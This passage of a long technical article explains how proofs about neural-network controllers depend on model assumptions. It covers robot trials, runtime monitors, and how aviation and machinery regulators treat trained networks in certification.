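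But the competition could detect a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample or the benchmark had a known answer. A mistake like the pooling bug can stay hidden until somebody verifies a network with an unusual layer. A developer who understands every line of the code might notice the faulty assumption. If nobody has read all the code, users depend almost entirely on tests, and the tests have to be repeated whenever the assistant rewrites part of the program.

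Certificates would make this much less of a problem, because people would need to read and trust only the checker. The verifier could change every day, and the checker would reject the certificates from a faulty version. The bugs in α,β-CROWN and Marabou show that human-written verifiers would benefit too. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. For now, an engineer who relies on a proof without a certificate can at least repeat it with a second verifier that uses separate code to compute bounds.

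## Does a proof about a model hold for the physical robot?

A certificate that passes an independent checker shows that the verifier's conclusion follows from the files it received. In a closed-loop proof, those files include equations that someone wrote to model the robot's body and surroundings. The proof holds for the physical robot only if the equations and the limits stated with them match the real robot and its surroundings.

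### Five assumptions

In the earlier example of the robot on a track, the network is $u = -1.5x$. Each step moves the robot from $x$ to $-0.5x$, so a robot that starts within 1 m of the target stays within 1 m of it, even if gusts push it by up to 0.1 m per step. In each case in the table, one assumption fails and the network stays the same.

| Assumption in the proof | What the real robot does | Result |
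|---|---|---|
| Plant: the wheels travel as far as commanded | They travel 40% farther | The position becomes $-1.1x$, and the swings grow by 10% per step |
| Disturbance: gusts of up to 0.1 m | A gust of 0.6 m hits it | From 1 m, it can land 1.1 m away on the other side |
| Timing: each command uses the current position | The command uses the position one step earlier | From rest at 1 m, it is 2 m away on the other side after two steps |
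| Sensor: the position reading is exact | The reading is 0.4 m too high | From 1 m, it lands 1.1 m away on the other side |
| Start: within 1 m of the target | It starts 2.5 m away | It is still 1.25 m away after one step |

The benchmarks Sasaki and colleagues describe rest on assumptions that few physical machines would meet. Their single pendulum has no friction, and its gravity is 1 instead of 9.81 m/s², so a proof about it doesn't cover a pendulum on a laboratory bench. In the unicycle problem, the car's acceleration may differ from the commanded one by at most 0.0001. If the units are metres and seconds, a one-degree slope in the road would change the acceleration by about 1,700 times that limit. JuliaReach's team also treated this difference as constant during each run, so their proof doesn't cover one that varies.

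The starting states can be just as restrictive. In the car-following problem, the lead car begins 79 to 100 m ahead. A car that cuts in 40 m ahead violates the requirement immediately, because the required gap at 30 m/s is 52 m.

An engineer can widen any of these limits, but the proof may then fail. Lin and colleagues note that limits on sensor error can always be made wide enough to include every error the robot will encounter, but that doing so makes the analysis more pessimistic.

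### One pendulum, two answers

The single pendulum also shows how much can depend on timing. It starts 1 to 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) from upright, and a network applies a torque to raise it. The network updates the torque every 0.05 s and holds it constant in between. From 0.5 s to 1 s, the pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved this property in about four seconds or less.

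The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously. Under that assumption, a simulated pendulum that starts at the largest angle and speed is still outside the permitted range after 0.5 s, so the same network violates the same requirement.

Both answers can be right because they concern different closed loops. A simpler loop can also fail when its network reacts faster. Suppose a network sets the track robot's velocity to $-x$ metres per second. The robot starts 1 m from the target and must get within 0.3 m of it in one second, then stay that close.

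- With an update every 0.5 s, the robot drives at 1 m/s until it is 0.5 m away, then at 0.5 m/s until it is 0.25 m away, and it keeps getting closer after that. It meets the requirement.
- With continuous updates, the robot slows down all the way and is still $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ m away after one second. It fails.
- With an update every 2.5 s, the robot reaches the target after one second but drives on, and it is 1.5 m away on the other side when the next update comes. It fails, and later swings are even wider.

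A proof for one update rate therefore doesn't cover a slower or faster one, so an engineer who installs a faster computer has to repeat the analysis. The proof also doesn't cover a processor that sometimes misses a deadline, unless the analysis lets the interval between updates vary. The pendulum's margin must be thin, since commands at most 0.05 s old can reverse the result.

### Reflections in a hallway

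In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural controllers for a small racing car and then drove the car around a square of hallways with right-angle turns. The network takes distances from a laser scanner (lidar) as input and sets the steering angle, while a constant throttle gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The researchers trained 12 controllers, each using 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays, with two reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG and TD3) and two network sizes (two layers of 64 or 128 neurons).

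To verify the car and network as a closed loop, the verifier, Verisig, needed a formula for the scanner's readings. In a hallway with known walls, geometry gives the length of each ray. If a wall is 1 m away and a ray meets it at 60 degrees from the perpendicular, the scanner should read $1/\cos 60° = 2$ m. Near a corner, a small change in the car's position can change which wall a ray hits, so Verisig has to follow both cases. Analyzing the network took only about 10% of Verisig's running time.

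The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, which takes it through one turn. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. Verisig proved that seven of the 12 controllers met the specification, after the researchers cut the strip into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 cm wide. Verifying each piece took more than an hour on average. Four other controllers exceeded the time limit, and the tool crashed on the last.

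Each controller then drove ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. Adding up the published results gives these totals:

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
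| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

When a surface reflects a ray away, the scanner registers open space where there is a wall. The formula in the proof does not include such rays. With the reflective surfaces uncovered, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs. Some rays still failed when the surfaces were covered, and the verified controllers crashed six times.

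Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the hallway resembles the model. Their counts support a weaker claim, because controllers without a proof did just as well there (90% safe runs against 91%). The effort a proof required was more informative. The five controllers that Verisig could verify in 0.5 cm pieces were each safe in nine of ten uncovered runs. Of the two that needed 0.2 cm pieces, one was safe in none and the other in two. Verisig needs smaller pieces when a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input, and such a network is probably also more likely to make errors when a few readings are false.

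The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays at random near the corner, but could not train a controller that withstood the missing rays. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats the reflections as adversarial noise in the scanner model.

### Recent hardware trials

Trials from 2025 and 2026 test weaker guarantees on more robots. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), He, Huang and colleagues ran a small network on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, among obstacles in a laboratory. For each state along a run, a verifier bounds the commands the network could give if every input were off by up to 0.01. The program then picks nine commands within those bounds, simulates each for one control interval and checks for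 collisions. The safety rate is the share of states that pass.

The robot collided in 8.0% of 500 real runs, compared with 1.7% of runs in simulation, yet the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states passed the safety check. The check looks only one interval ahead, so a robot on course for an obstacle can pass it until shortly before the impact. He and colleagues say that their formal guarantee covers only the bounds on the commands. They attribute the lower success rate on the real robot partly to sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands, neither of which would fully show up in a one-step simulation with exact timing.

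*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes a quadrotor controller that failed in flight despite a proof of stability. The controller was linear, and a Lyapunov function proved it stable for a linear model that leaves out nonlinear effects and disturbances. In an indoor flight cage, it completed a course of waypoints in still air but failed when a powerful fan was blowing. The researchers attribute the failure to the fan together with the mismatch between the model and the quadrotor.

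Two neural policies completed the course in the same wind with only a statistical guarantee from simulation, which put the chance of a violation at no more than 1% with 99% confidence. That guarantee also depends on a model, so the result doesn't show that statistical checks are safer in general. Two policies from an earlier stage of training had passed the same check on a smaller set of starting states, but neither could complete the course in a more detailed simulator of the drone.

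Corsi and colleagues tested their design, in which a small verified network chooses the actions, on a Stretch 2 robot indoors. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the runtime shield. Without it, the robot collided in 27.8% of runs, or five out of 18. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs with or without the shield. The shield helped, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

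In a smaller demonstration, *ROVER* (2025) tested a policy on a TurtleBot3, another wheeled robot, before and after retraining the policy with the help of verification. The course was a quarter of the simulated size, and the robot drove at half speed. It reached the goal with both versions of the policy, though it turned more often than in simulation.

None of these trials tested a physical robot whose neural controller had a sound proof covering the whole closed loop. The racing car remains the most direct test of that case here.

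### Fitting the model to the robot

Engineers can reduce the mismatch by widening the model until it covers all the robot's recorded behavior. Suppose the model of the track robot predicts positions of 0.50, 0.20 and −0.10 m for three recorded steps, and the robot ends up at 0.53, 0.18 and −0.14 m. The largest error is 0.04 m, so the model covers all three steps if the engineers add a disturbance of up to 0.04 m in either direction. For the network $u = -0.5x$, a proof with this disturbance shows that the robot approaches the zone within 0.08 m of the target.

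The general condition is reachset conformance. A model satisfies it if, at every time step and in every test case, the model's reachable set contains every output that the real system can produce. The robot then can't produce any output that the model can't reach. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls this condition necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to a real system. But nobody can compute the reachable set of a physical robot, so conformance has to be checked against measurements instead. The proof must also use the same reachability algorithm as the conformance test, or one that overestimates more, because a more precise algorithm could produce smaller sets that leave out some of the measurements.

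Researchers look for the smallest model that meets the condition, because unnecessary width makes proofs fail. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) combines this search with the design of the controller. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends the search to robots that touch things. The equations change on contact, so each mode of motion and each transition between modes has its own disturbance sets.

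Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, keep the engineers' equations and fit only the sizes of the disturbance and error sets, using a linear program. They also bound the chance that the fitted model covers a new recording. With $n$ independent recordings and $d$ adjustable sizes, this chance is on average at least

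$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

The test data came from a KUKA industrial robot arm with six joints. With 200 recordings of half a second each and seven adjustable sizes, the formula guarantees that a fitted model will enclose a new recording with a probability of at least 96.5%. The fitted models enclosed about 98% of new recordings. On a simulated quadrotor, a simpler method that puts a box around the prediction errors gave sets about 30% wider.

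Even if the model's enclosure covers 98% of half-second windows, the arm will probably leave it at some point in a longer run. A one-minute run contains 120 windows. If the windows were independent, the arm would leave the enclosure at least once in about nine runs out of ten. The proof would then no longer apply, although the arm wouldn't necessarily hit anything.

The guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the recordings, and Lützow and colleagues state that it doesn't hold when operating conditions change. For example, recordings made in still air don't include the effect of a fan, and recordings from a hallway with covered surfaces contain few missing rays. Retraining the network can cause the same problem, because the new controller may produce states and commands that the old one never did.

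Even for recorded behaviour, checking conformance at each time step doesn't check how one step follows from another. In the pendulum and quadrotor tests, the reachset-conformant models enclosed nearly all new measurements but could not reproduce any new run from start to finish. This doesn't matter for a requirement such as "never touch the wall". For a requirement about the order of events, such as lifting a cup before turning, the model must reproduce whole runs. Lützow and colleagues can also fit models that do this, with sets of nearly the same size.

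### Checking assumptions during operation

A runtime monitor can detect conditions that the recordings missed. If the fitted model predicts that the track robot's next position will be between 0.46 and 0.54 m and the robot arrives at 0.65 m, an assumption has failed. The monitor can then switch the robot to a fallback, such as stopping.

But by then it may be too late. Suppose the stopping robot approaches at 1 m/s on the slick floor, which allows at most 0.2 m/s² of braking, and begins to brake 2 m from the obstacle. At first the network commands less braking than the floor allows, so the monitor detects nothing wrong. When the command passes 0.2 m/s², the robot is about 1.9 m from the obstacle and needs more than 2.4 m to stop, so even a monitor that reacts instantly can't prevent the crash.

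A brief test of the brakes 3 m from the obstacle would have revealed the problem in time. A monitor therefore has to check an assumption while a safe response is still possible, and this may require the robot to do something it otherwise wouldn't.

False sensor readings leave even less time. Ivanov and colleagues' model assumes ten scans a second, so at top speed the car travels 24 cm between scans, and the proof allows it to come within 30 cm of a wall. If a monitor waits for a second bad scan before raising an alarm, the car can cover most of those 30 cm first. A monitor that reacts to the first bad scan may stop the car at every open doorway, because a doorway and a reflected ray can both look like open space.

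In Corsi and colleagues' shield, a monitor checks at every step whether the small network's inputs lie in the certified region. On the physical robot, that region covered 77.1% of the possible inputs, and the shield was active in 7.8% of steps. The monitor doesn't check whether the wheels grip or whether the laser readings are accurate, and the researchers' guarantee is conditional on properly calibrated sensors. If a faulty beam wrongly shows 3 m of free space, the input can still lie in the certified region, in which case the robot carries out the network's command unchanged.

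## How does aviation certification use this evidence?

Before a neural network can fly on a certified aircraft, the manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the network is safe enough for its task. The regulator is EASA in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both are working out which parts of their long-standing approval process for conventional software still suit a trained network, and what evidence could replace the rest.

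### From requirements to code

Engineers first assess how a failure of the function would affect the aircraft. The severity of that effect sets a design assurance level from A to E, and DO-178C imposes more objectives at the higher levels. One of these is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
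|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition changes the outcome of its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None, since DO-178C sets no objectives here |

Suppose the stopping robot had hand-written code that brakes if the distance is below 2 m and the speed is above zero. At level C, one test in which the robot brakes is enough to run the braking statement. Level B adds a test in which it doesn't brake. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the distance condition false, and one with only the speed condition false.

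Developers write these tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage. If some code never runs, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. Coverage is therefore mainly a way to find unintended behaviour. But Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that full coverage of a neural network reveals neither unintended behaviour nor gaps in the data. Developers also can't trace requirements to individual weights.

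Much of the existing certification process still applies to aircraft that use neural networks. The safety assessment of the aircraft stays largely the same, and developers can build and test the program that multiplies the weights under DO-178C because it is ordinary software. The process does not adequately cover the step between these two, in which training turns data into weights.

### Learning assurance

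EASA wants to fill this gap with what it calls learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's definition, which requires the developer to show that errors in the learning process "have been identified and corrected" and that the network meets its requirements with "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

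Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests of increasingly large parts up the other. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data, training the network and checking the trained model, which makes a W. The developer then converts the model into flight software and must show, under objective LM-06, that the conversion hasn't degraded the model's behaviour. If the aircraft carries a quantised version, the developer therefore needs further evidence beyond a proof about the original weights.

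Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA presentation, quotes the 2021 draft of EASA's objectives. Three of them bear directly on verification:

- LM-04 asks developers to "provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees".
- LM-10 asks them to "perform a requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour".
- LM-11 asks for "an analysis on the robustness (or stability)" of the learning algorithm and the trained model.

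Cofer uses "generalisation" for behaviour on inputs between the training points, "stability" for the effect of small disturbances around those points, and "robustness" for behaviour on inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain. Verification researchers call Cofer's stability "local robustness", so a paper that reports proofs of robustness may not cover behaviour near the boundary of the domain.

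Generalisation is the hardest of the three to prove because it concerns data not yet collected. The usual guarantee is a statistical limit, which requires independent test samples. But 10,000 camera frames can come from less than six minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If some frames go into the training set and their neighbours into the test set, the test result looks far better than it should. Brat's team therefore assigned whole blocks of video to training or testing and discarded the frames at the edges of each test block.

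Brat also warns that the methods EASA suggested for LM-04 assume that training, test and operational data come from the same distribution. This is plausible for predicting climb rates from a large archive of similar flights, but much less so for recognising runways, where new images will differ from the old ones. For the similar task of following a path, the NASA researchers built test sets increasingly different from the training data to see where performance dropped.

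### The European proposal

The objectives above come from concept papers, which are guidance. EASA (2026) says it published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, this rulemaking builds on the 2024 concept paper.

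EASA's framework has four levels, defined by how the AI and its human user share the work. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system acts with little or no human intervention while it operates. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2. A network that steered an aircraft while a pilot watched would probably be Level 2.

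These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, and both affect what a developer has to show. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would forbid learning during operation. Developers would retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change process. A proof about the old weights wouldn't cover the retrained network. Developers would also have to monitor the network's performance in service.

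The rules are far from final. Ryan reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that, as of 10 September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses. A second proposal, meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was planned for 2026 but had not yet appeared.

Guidance has moved faster. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a third version of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds material on Level 3 systems and on reinforcement learning, which earlier versions had mostly left out (EASA, 2026). This matters for robots because developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, as they did for the racing car in the hallway.

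### An unfinished industry standard

Regulators usually accept detailed methods from industry standards, as EASA and the FAA do with DO-178C. A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE, formed in 2019, is writing a standard for machine learning. It is known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft standard whose first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 but missed that date. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, has a target of June 2027.

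The first edition will cover only networks that are trained on examples with known answers (supervised learning) and frozen before use. Developers can't apply it to functions that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for those two levels.

EASA worries that the standard will come too late to support its rules, while the FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process and not enough on the finished network.

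### The American approach

The FAA has started with individual projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the agency favours existing approval processes and begins with less critical functions. The first approvals are to cover only "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, and not "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use. If an existing method doesn't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a replacement for that project in a document called an issue paper.

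The main example is a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is rated level D because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the results of testing it against its requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof in their account of the submission.

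A proof wasn't necessary at level D. Cofer describes level D software as a black box that developers test against its requirements, with almost no examination of how it works inside. The altitude network is a precedent for getting a neural network approved, but it doesn't show how the FAA would judge a proof.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics that it expects developers to turn into requirements. Verifiers are well suited to checking sensitivity, which is the change in the output when an input changes, and the network's behaviour inside its operational design domain, if somebody can specify it. Precision, expected error and level of confidence rest on comparisons with data or on statistics. Data completeness requires data that cover all valid input values.

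Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, says the first uses will likely be warnings that an aircraft may overrun the runway, followed by the detection of other traffic. Ryan, writing in September 2026, mentions no completed approval.

### Proofs about a bearing

EASA and Collins examined what proofs could contribute to certification in a joint project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), and published their report in April 2023. The test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground.

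A bearing also has the advantage that engineers know some things any good estimate must satisfy. Consider an invented estimator that predicts the remaining life $r$ in hours from the vibration $v$, between 0 and 10 mm/s:

$$r = 1000 - 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1) + 120\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-6).$$

Three kinds of property apply to it.

- **Robustness.** A measurement error of 0.1 mm/s must not change the estimate by more than 20 hours. This holds at every vibration level, because the steepest part of the function changes by 100 hours per mm/s, so the estimate moves by at most 10 hours.
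- **Monotonicity.** More vibration must never give a longer predicted life. This fails. The estimate is 500 hours at 6 mm/s but 540 hours at 8 mm/s.
- **If-then.** If the vibration is at least 7 mm/s, the estimate must be at most 300 hours. This also fails, since the estimate at 7 mm/s is 520 hours.

A real network could learn such a fault if crews always replaced bearings before they vibrated that badly, leaving few recordings of worn ones to train on. Tests on similar recordings would miss the fault. To look for it, a verifier can compare two copies of the network, giving the second a higher vibration but otherwise identical inputs, and search for a case where the second estimate is longer.

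EASA concludes from the project that formal methods can be used to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, which all correspond to objectives in its concept paper. The researchers relied on statistical methods for data quality. No calculation on the weights can show that the recordings include enough types of bearing or are labelled correctly. The researchers also found that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks with many inputs.

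ForMuLA contributed to a larger project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on MLEAP, looking for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. The project studied representative data, generalisation and robustness (EASA, 2024). Its cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, inspection of aircraft from images, and ACAS Xu.

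Neither project led to proofs being accepted in place of other evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA is still exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance.

### Can a proof replace tests?

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers of conventional software replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they justify that the method is sound. They still have to run tests on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about source code doesn't show that the compiler and the processor work as assumed.

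The same reasoning applies to requirements such as monotonicity. Once a sound verifier has proved that the requirement holds for every permitted input, more tests of the same model can't find a violation. Testing the installed network is still worthwhile because it may reveal rounding errors, a faulty conversion or the wrong weights.

A proof can do little to verify other requirements. Suppose the estimate has to be within 50 hours of the true remaining life for 95% of bearings. No formula gives the true life of a bearing, so engineers have to run bearings until they fail and compare the estimates with the actual remaining life.

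The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track how the systems reach their decisions. Neither tests nor proofs answer this objection. A proof, for example, can establish that a network obeys a limit without explaining why. EASA's guidance therefore treats explainability as a separate requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps as one way to explain a network's decisions, although some kinds of heat map barely change when a network loses everything it has learned.

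### Qualifying the verifier

A regulator that accepts a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. Qualification means showing that the tool does what the developer relies on it to do.

The work needed to qualify a tool depends on the damage an error in it could cause. A tool that generates flight code has to meet the strictest requirements because it can put a mistake into the aircraft, while a verifier can only fail to detect a mistake that is already there. If the developer uses the verifier just to automate one check, the lowest of five qualification levels is enough. If the proof also justifies leaving out other checks on level A or B software, the verifier has to be qualified one level higher, which requires more evidence about the verifier.

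Most neural network verifiers come from research groups that change them often. Qualification applies to a particular version, so a team that wanted the latest improvements would have to repeat at least part of the qualification work.

If the verifier produces proof certificates and a small checker examines every one, the developer could qualify the checker instead of the verifier. EASA's 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools in aviation companies, which may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output.

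Objective LM-03 requires developers to qualify training software only if they claim credit for the training process itself, and EASA prefers them to rely on that process as little as possible. A developer could therefore use certified training without qualifying the training software, provided that a trusted verifier checks the finished network.

### Small boxes in a large domain

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* says that EASA's guidance calls for stable and robust behaviour across the entire operational design domain, including edge cases. However, many published proofs cover only small boxes around individual test inputs.

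For a network with five inputs, a verifier might prove that the answer stays stable around each of 1,000 test points when every input moves by up to 1% of its range in either direction. Each proof then covers a box that is 2% as wide as the domain in every dimension and fills $0.02^5$ of its volume. Even if no boxes overlap, all 1,000 together cover about three millionths of the domain.

Even complete coverage of the inputs wouldn't make the network's answers correct. The bearing estimator is stable at every vibration level, but above 6 mm/s it wrongly predicts that bearings last longer as vibration increases.

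EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, or hypercubes, and checking whether each one has enough data and whether the model is stable there. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) links this to objectives DM-08 and LM-16, and treats the growing number of dimensions as the main obstacle. With ten intervals per input, five inputs give 100,000 boxes, which a verifier would check in about 28 hours at one second per box. Ten inputs would give ten billion boxes and take more than 300 years.

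To prove that a network is correct in a box of inputs, as well as stable, a verifier needs the correct outputs for that box. ACAS Xu's original table provides them, but a bearing network has no equivalent. Engineers can write a few rules for the network, such as monotonicity, but must judge the rest of its behaviour from data.

### Critical functions and small networks

The case for using proofs in certification is strongest for small networks in critical functions. Cofer proposes two ways to begin. One is to approve networks at level D based on tests. The other is to allow small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, potentially up to level A, if the developer can justify that they have no unintended behaviour. That justification could come from formal methods, traditional mathematics or extremely dense data. Cofer says complex networks, such as those that process images, can't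 yet meet these objectives.

Regulators have so far allowed neural networks only at the lower assurance levels. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially not accept networks in level A or B items, however small the networks are. This caution is reasonable because there is little experience with such networks in service and no agreed standard. But it also means that proofs currently have the least influence on approvals at the highest levels, where they could add the most. Even a complete proof of every written requirement would not yet get a network accepted at level A, while at level D tests can be enough.

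An analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network shows what a verifier could contribute at the higher levels. According to Cofer's summary, researchers used Marabou to confirm that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction when the two are less than 2,750 m apart. They also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance in the analysis, a fault that structural coverage could not have revealed.

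Collins also demonstrated a safeguard for such a network with a test aircraft and an intruder. A conventional backup planner computed its own avoidance route, and a monitoring program predicted where the network's route and the backup route would lead and selected one. The trials included a deliberately defective network. A design like this can limit the damage from an error that tests and proofs have missed. But EASA doesn't lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system, so the developer would still have to meet all the requirements of the network's assigned level.

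## How do rules for ground robots and vehicles treat a trained network?

Aviation regulators ask for more evidence about a network when its failure could cause more harm. Makers of ground robots usually avoid most of this work by letting the network drive while a separate, simpler system protects people. They can certify that simpler system by long-established methods. Current rules for warehouse vehicles and robot arms fit this arrangement well, but they are much less settled for a robot that relies on its network alone to keep people safe.

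### Safety functions and their reliability

A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. For a mobile robot, the most important one is usually the protective stop, which halts the robot when somebody gets too close. Making such functions reliable enough is called functional safety. Engineers follow IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 13849 for the control systems of machines.

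Under ISO 13849, an engineer asks how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. The answers determine the required performance level, from a to e. A heavy robot that works among people all day, but slowly enough for them to step aside, needs level d.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures, fewer than one in | Comparable level in IEC 61508 |
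|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours | None |
| b | 100,000 hours | SIL 1 |
| c | 330,000 hours | SIL 1 |
| d | 1 million hours | SIL 2 |
| e | 10 million hours | SIL 3 |

These rates describe random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. Engineers calculate them from data on the components and duplicate parts so that one fault can't disable the stop. A software mistake, by contrast, is present from the start and takes effect whenever the software receives an input that triggers it. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development methods for software instead of a failure rate, with stricter methods at higher levels.

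A network's errors are like software mistakes, but the methods prescribed for preventing such mistakes assume that developers can trace requirements to code. Trials can't easily replace these methods, because testers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a network meets the failure rate required for performance level d.

### A sensor that can be certified

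Many warehouse robots carry a safety laser scanner. It measures distances by timing the echoes of infrared pulses, and it switches off its output signals if anything enters a protective field around the robot. The robot then brakes, whatever its navigation software commands. The scanner also tests itself continuously and switches off the same signals if it finds an internal fault.

Engineers can specify in physical terms what the scanner must detect. IEC 61496-3, the standard for such scanners, requires them to detect objects that reflect as little as 1.8% of the light, darker than most clothing. A typical scanner can detect anything at least 70 mm wide, about the width of a leg. A tester can put an object of that size and darkness anywhere in the field and check that the robot stops.

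Nobody can write a comparable requirement for a neural network that recognises people in camera images. Self-tests are also less useful, because the network can miss a person even when the hardware has no faults. Each time developers retrain the network, they have to repeat at least part of the assessment.

A maker who relies on a safety scanner to stop the robot can retrain the navigation network freely, as long as the new version can't change the scanner's protective field or delay the braking. But the scanner usually measures in only one horizontal plane near the floor, so it can detect a person's legs but miss a load that sticks out from a shelf at head height.

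### Robot arms and humanoids

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, follows the same approach. ISO published a new edition in 2025, with one part for robots and one for complete installations. The new edition states the required safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition and sorts robots into classes with different functional safety requirements. It also includes the rules for people and robots working side by side, which ISO had published separately. Limits on speed, force and distance have to hold whether a person programmed the arm's movements or a network generates them.

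A robot arm's protective stop can end by cutting the power, because the brakes then hold the joints. Cutting the power to a humanoid robot is dangerous because the robot would fall over, and one that is 1.7 m tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 m. The alternative is to keep the power on while the robot steps to a stable position or lowers itself to the floor. But the balance controller then has to work throughout the stop, and in many humanoids that controller is a trained network.

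The network is then part of the safety function, and the maker has to show that it is reliable enough. Since 2025, ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. Proofs about small controllers could be especially useful for these robots, but contact with the ground makes the equations of their motion hard to analyse.

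### European machinery law from January 2027

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the law for most ground robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Some older articles give the original date of 14 January, but IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes the official correction that changed it.

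For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the product and declares that it meets the law. The exceptions are in Annex I of the regulation. For products in Part A, the manufacturer must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess them. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to perform their safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machines with such systems built in, though the notified body then assesses only those systems.

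Devices that detect people, such as the laser scanner, are in Part B. Their makers can assess the product themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised as covering the relevant requirements. A scanner and a self-evolving network that do the same job can therefore face different procedures.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights no longer change. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because a frozen network's behaviour still comes from learning. Intertek sells assessment services, so it would benefit from this reading.

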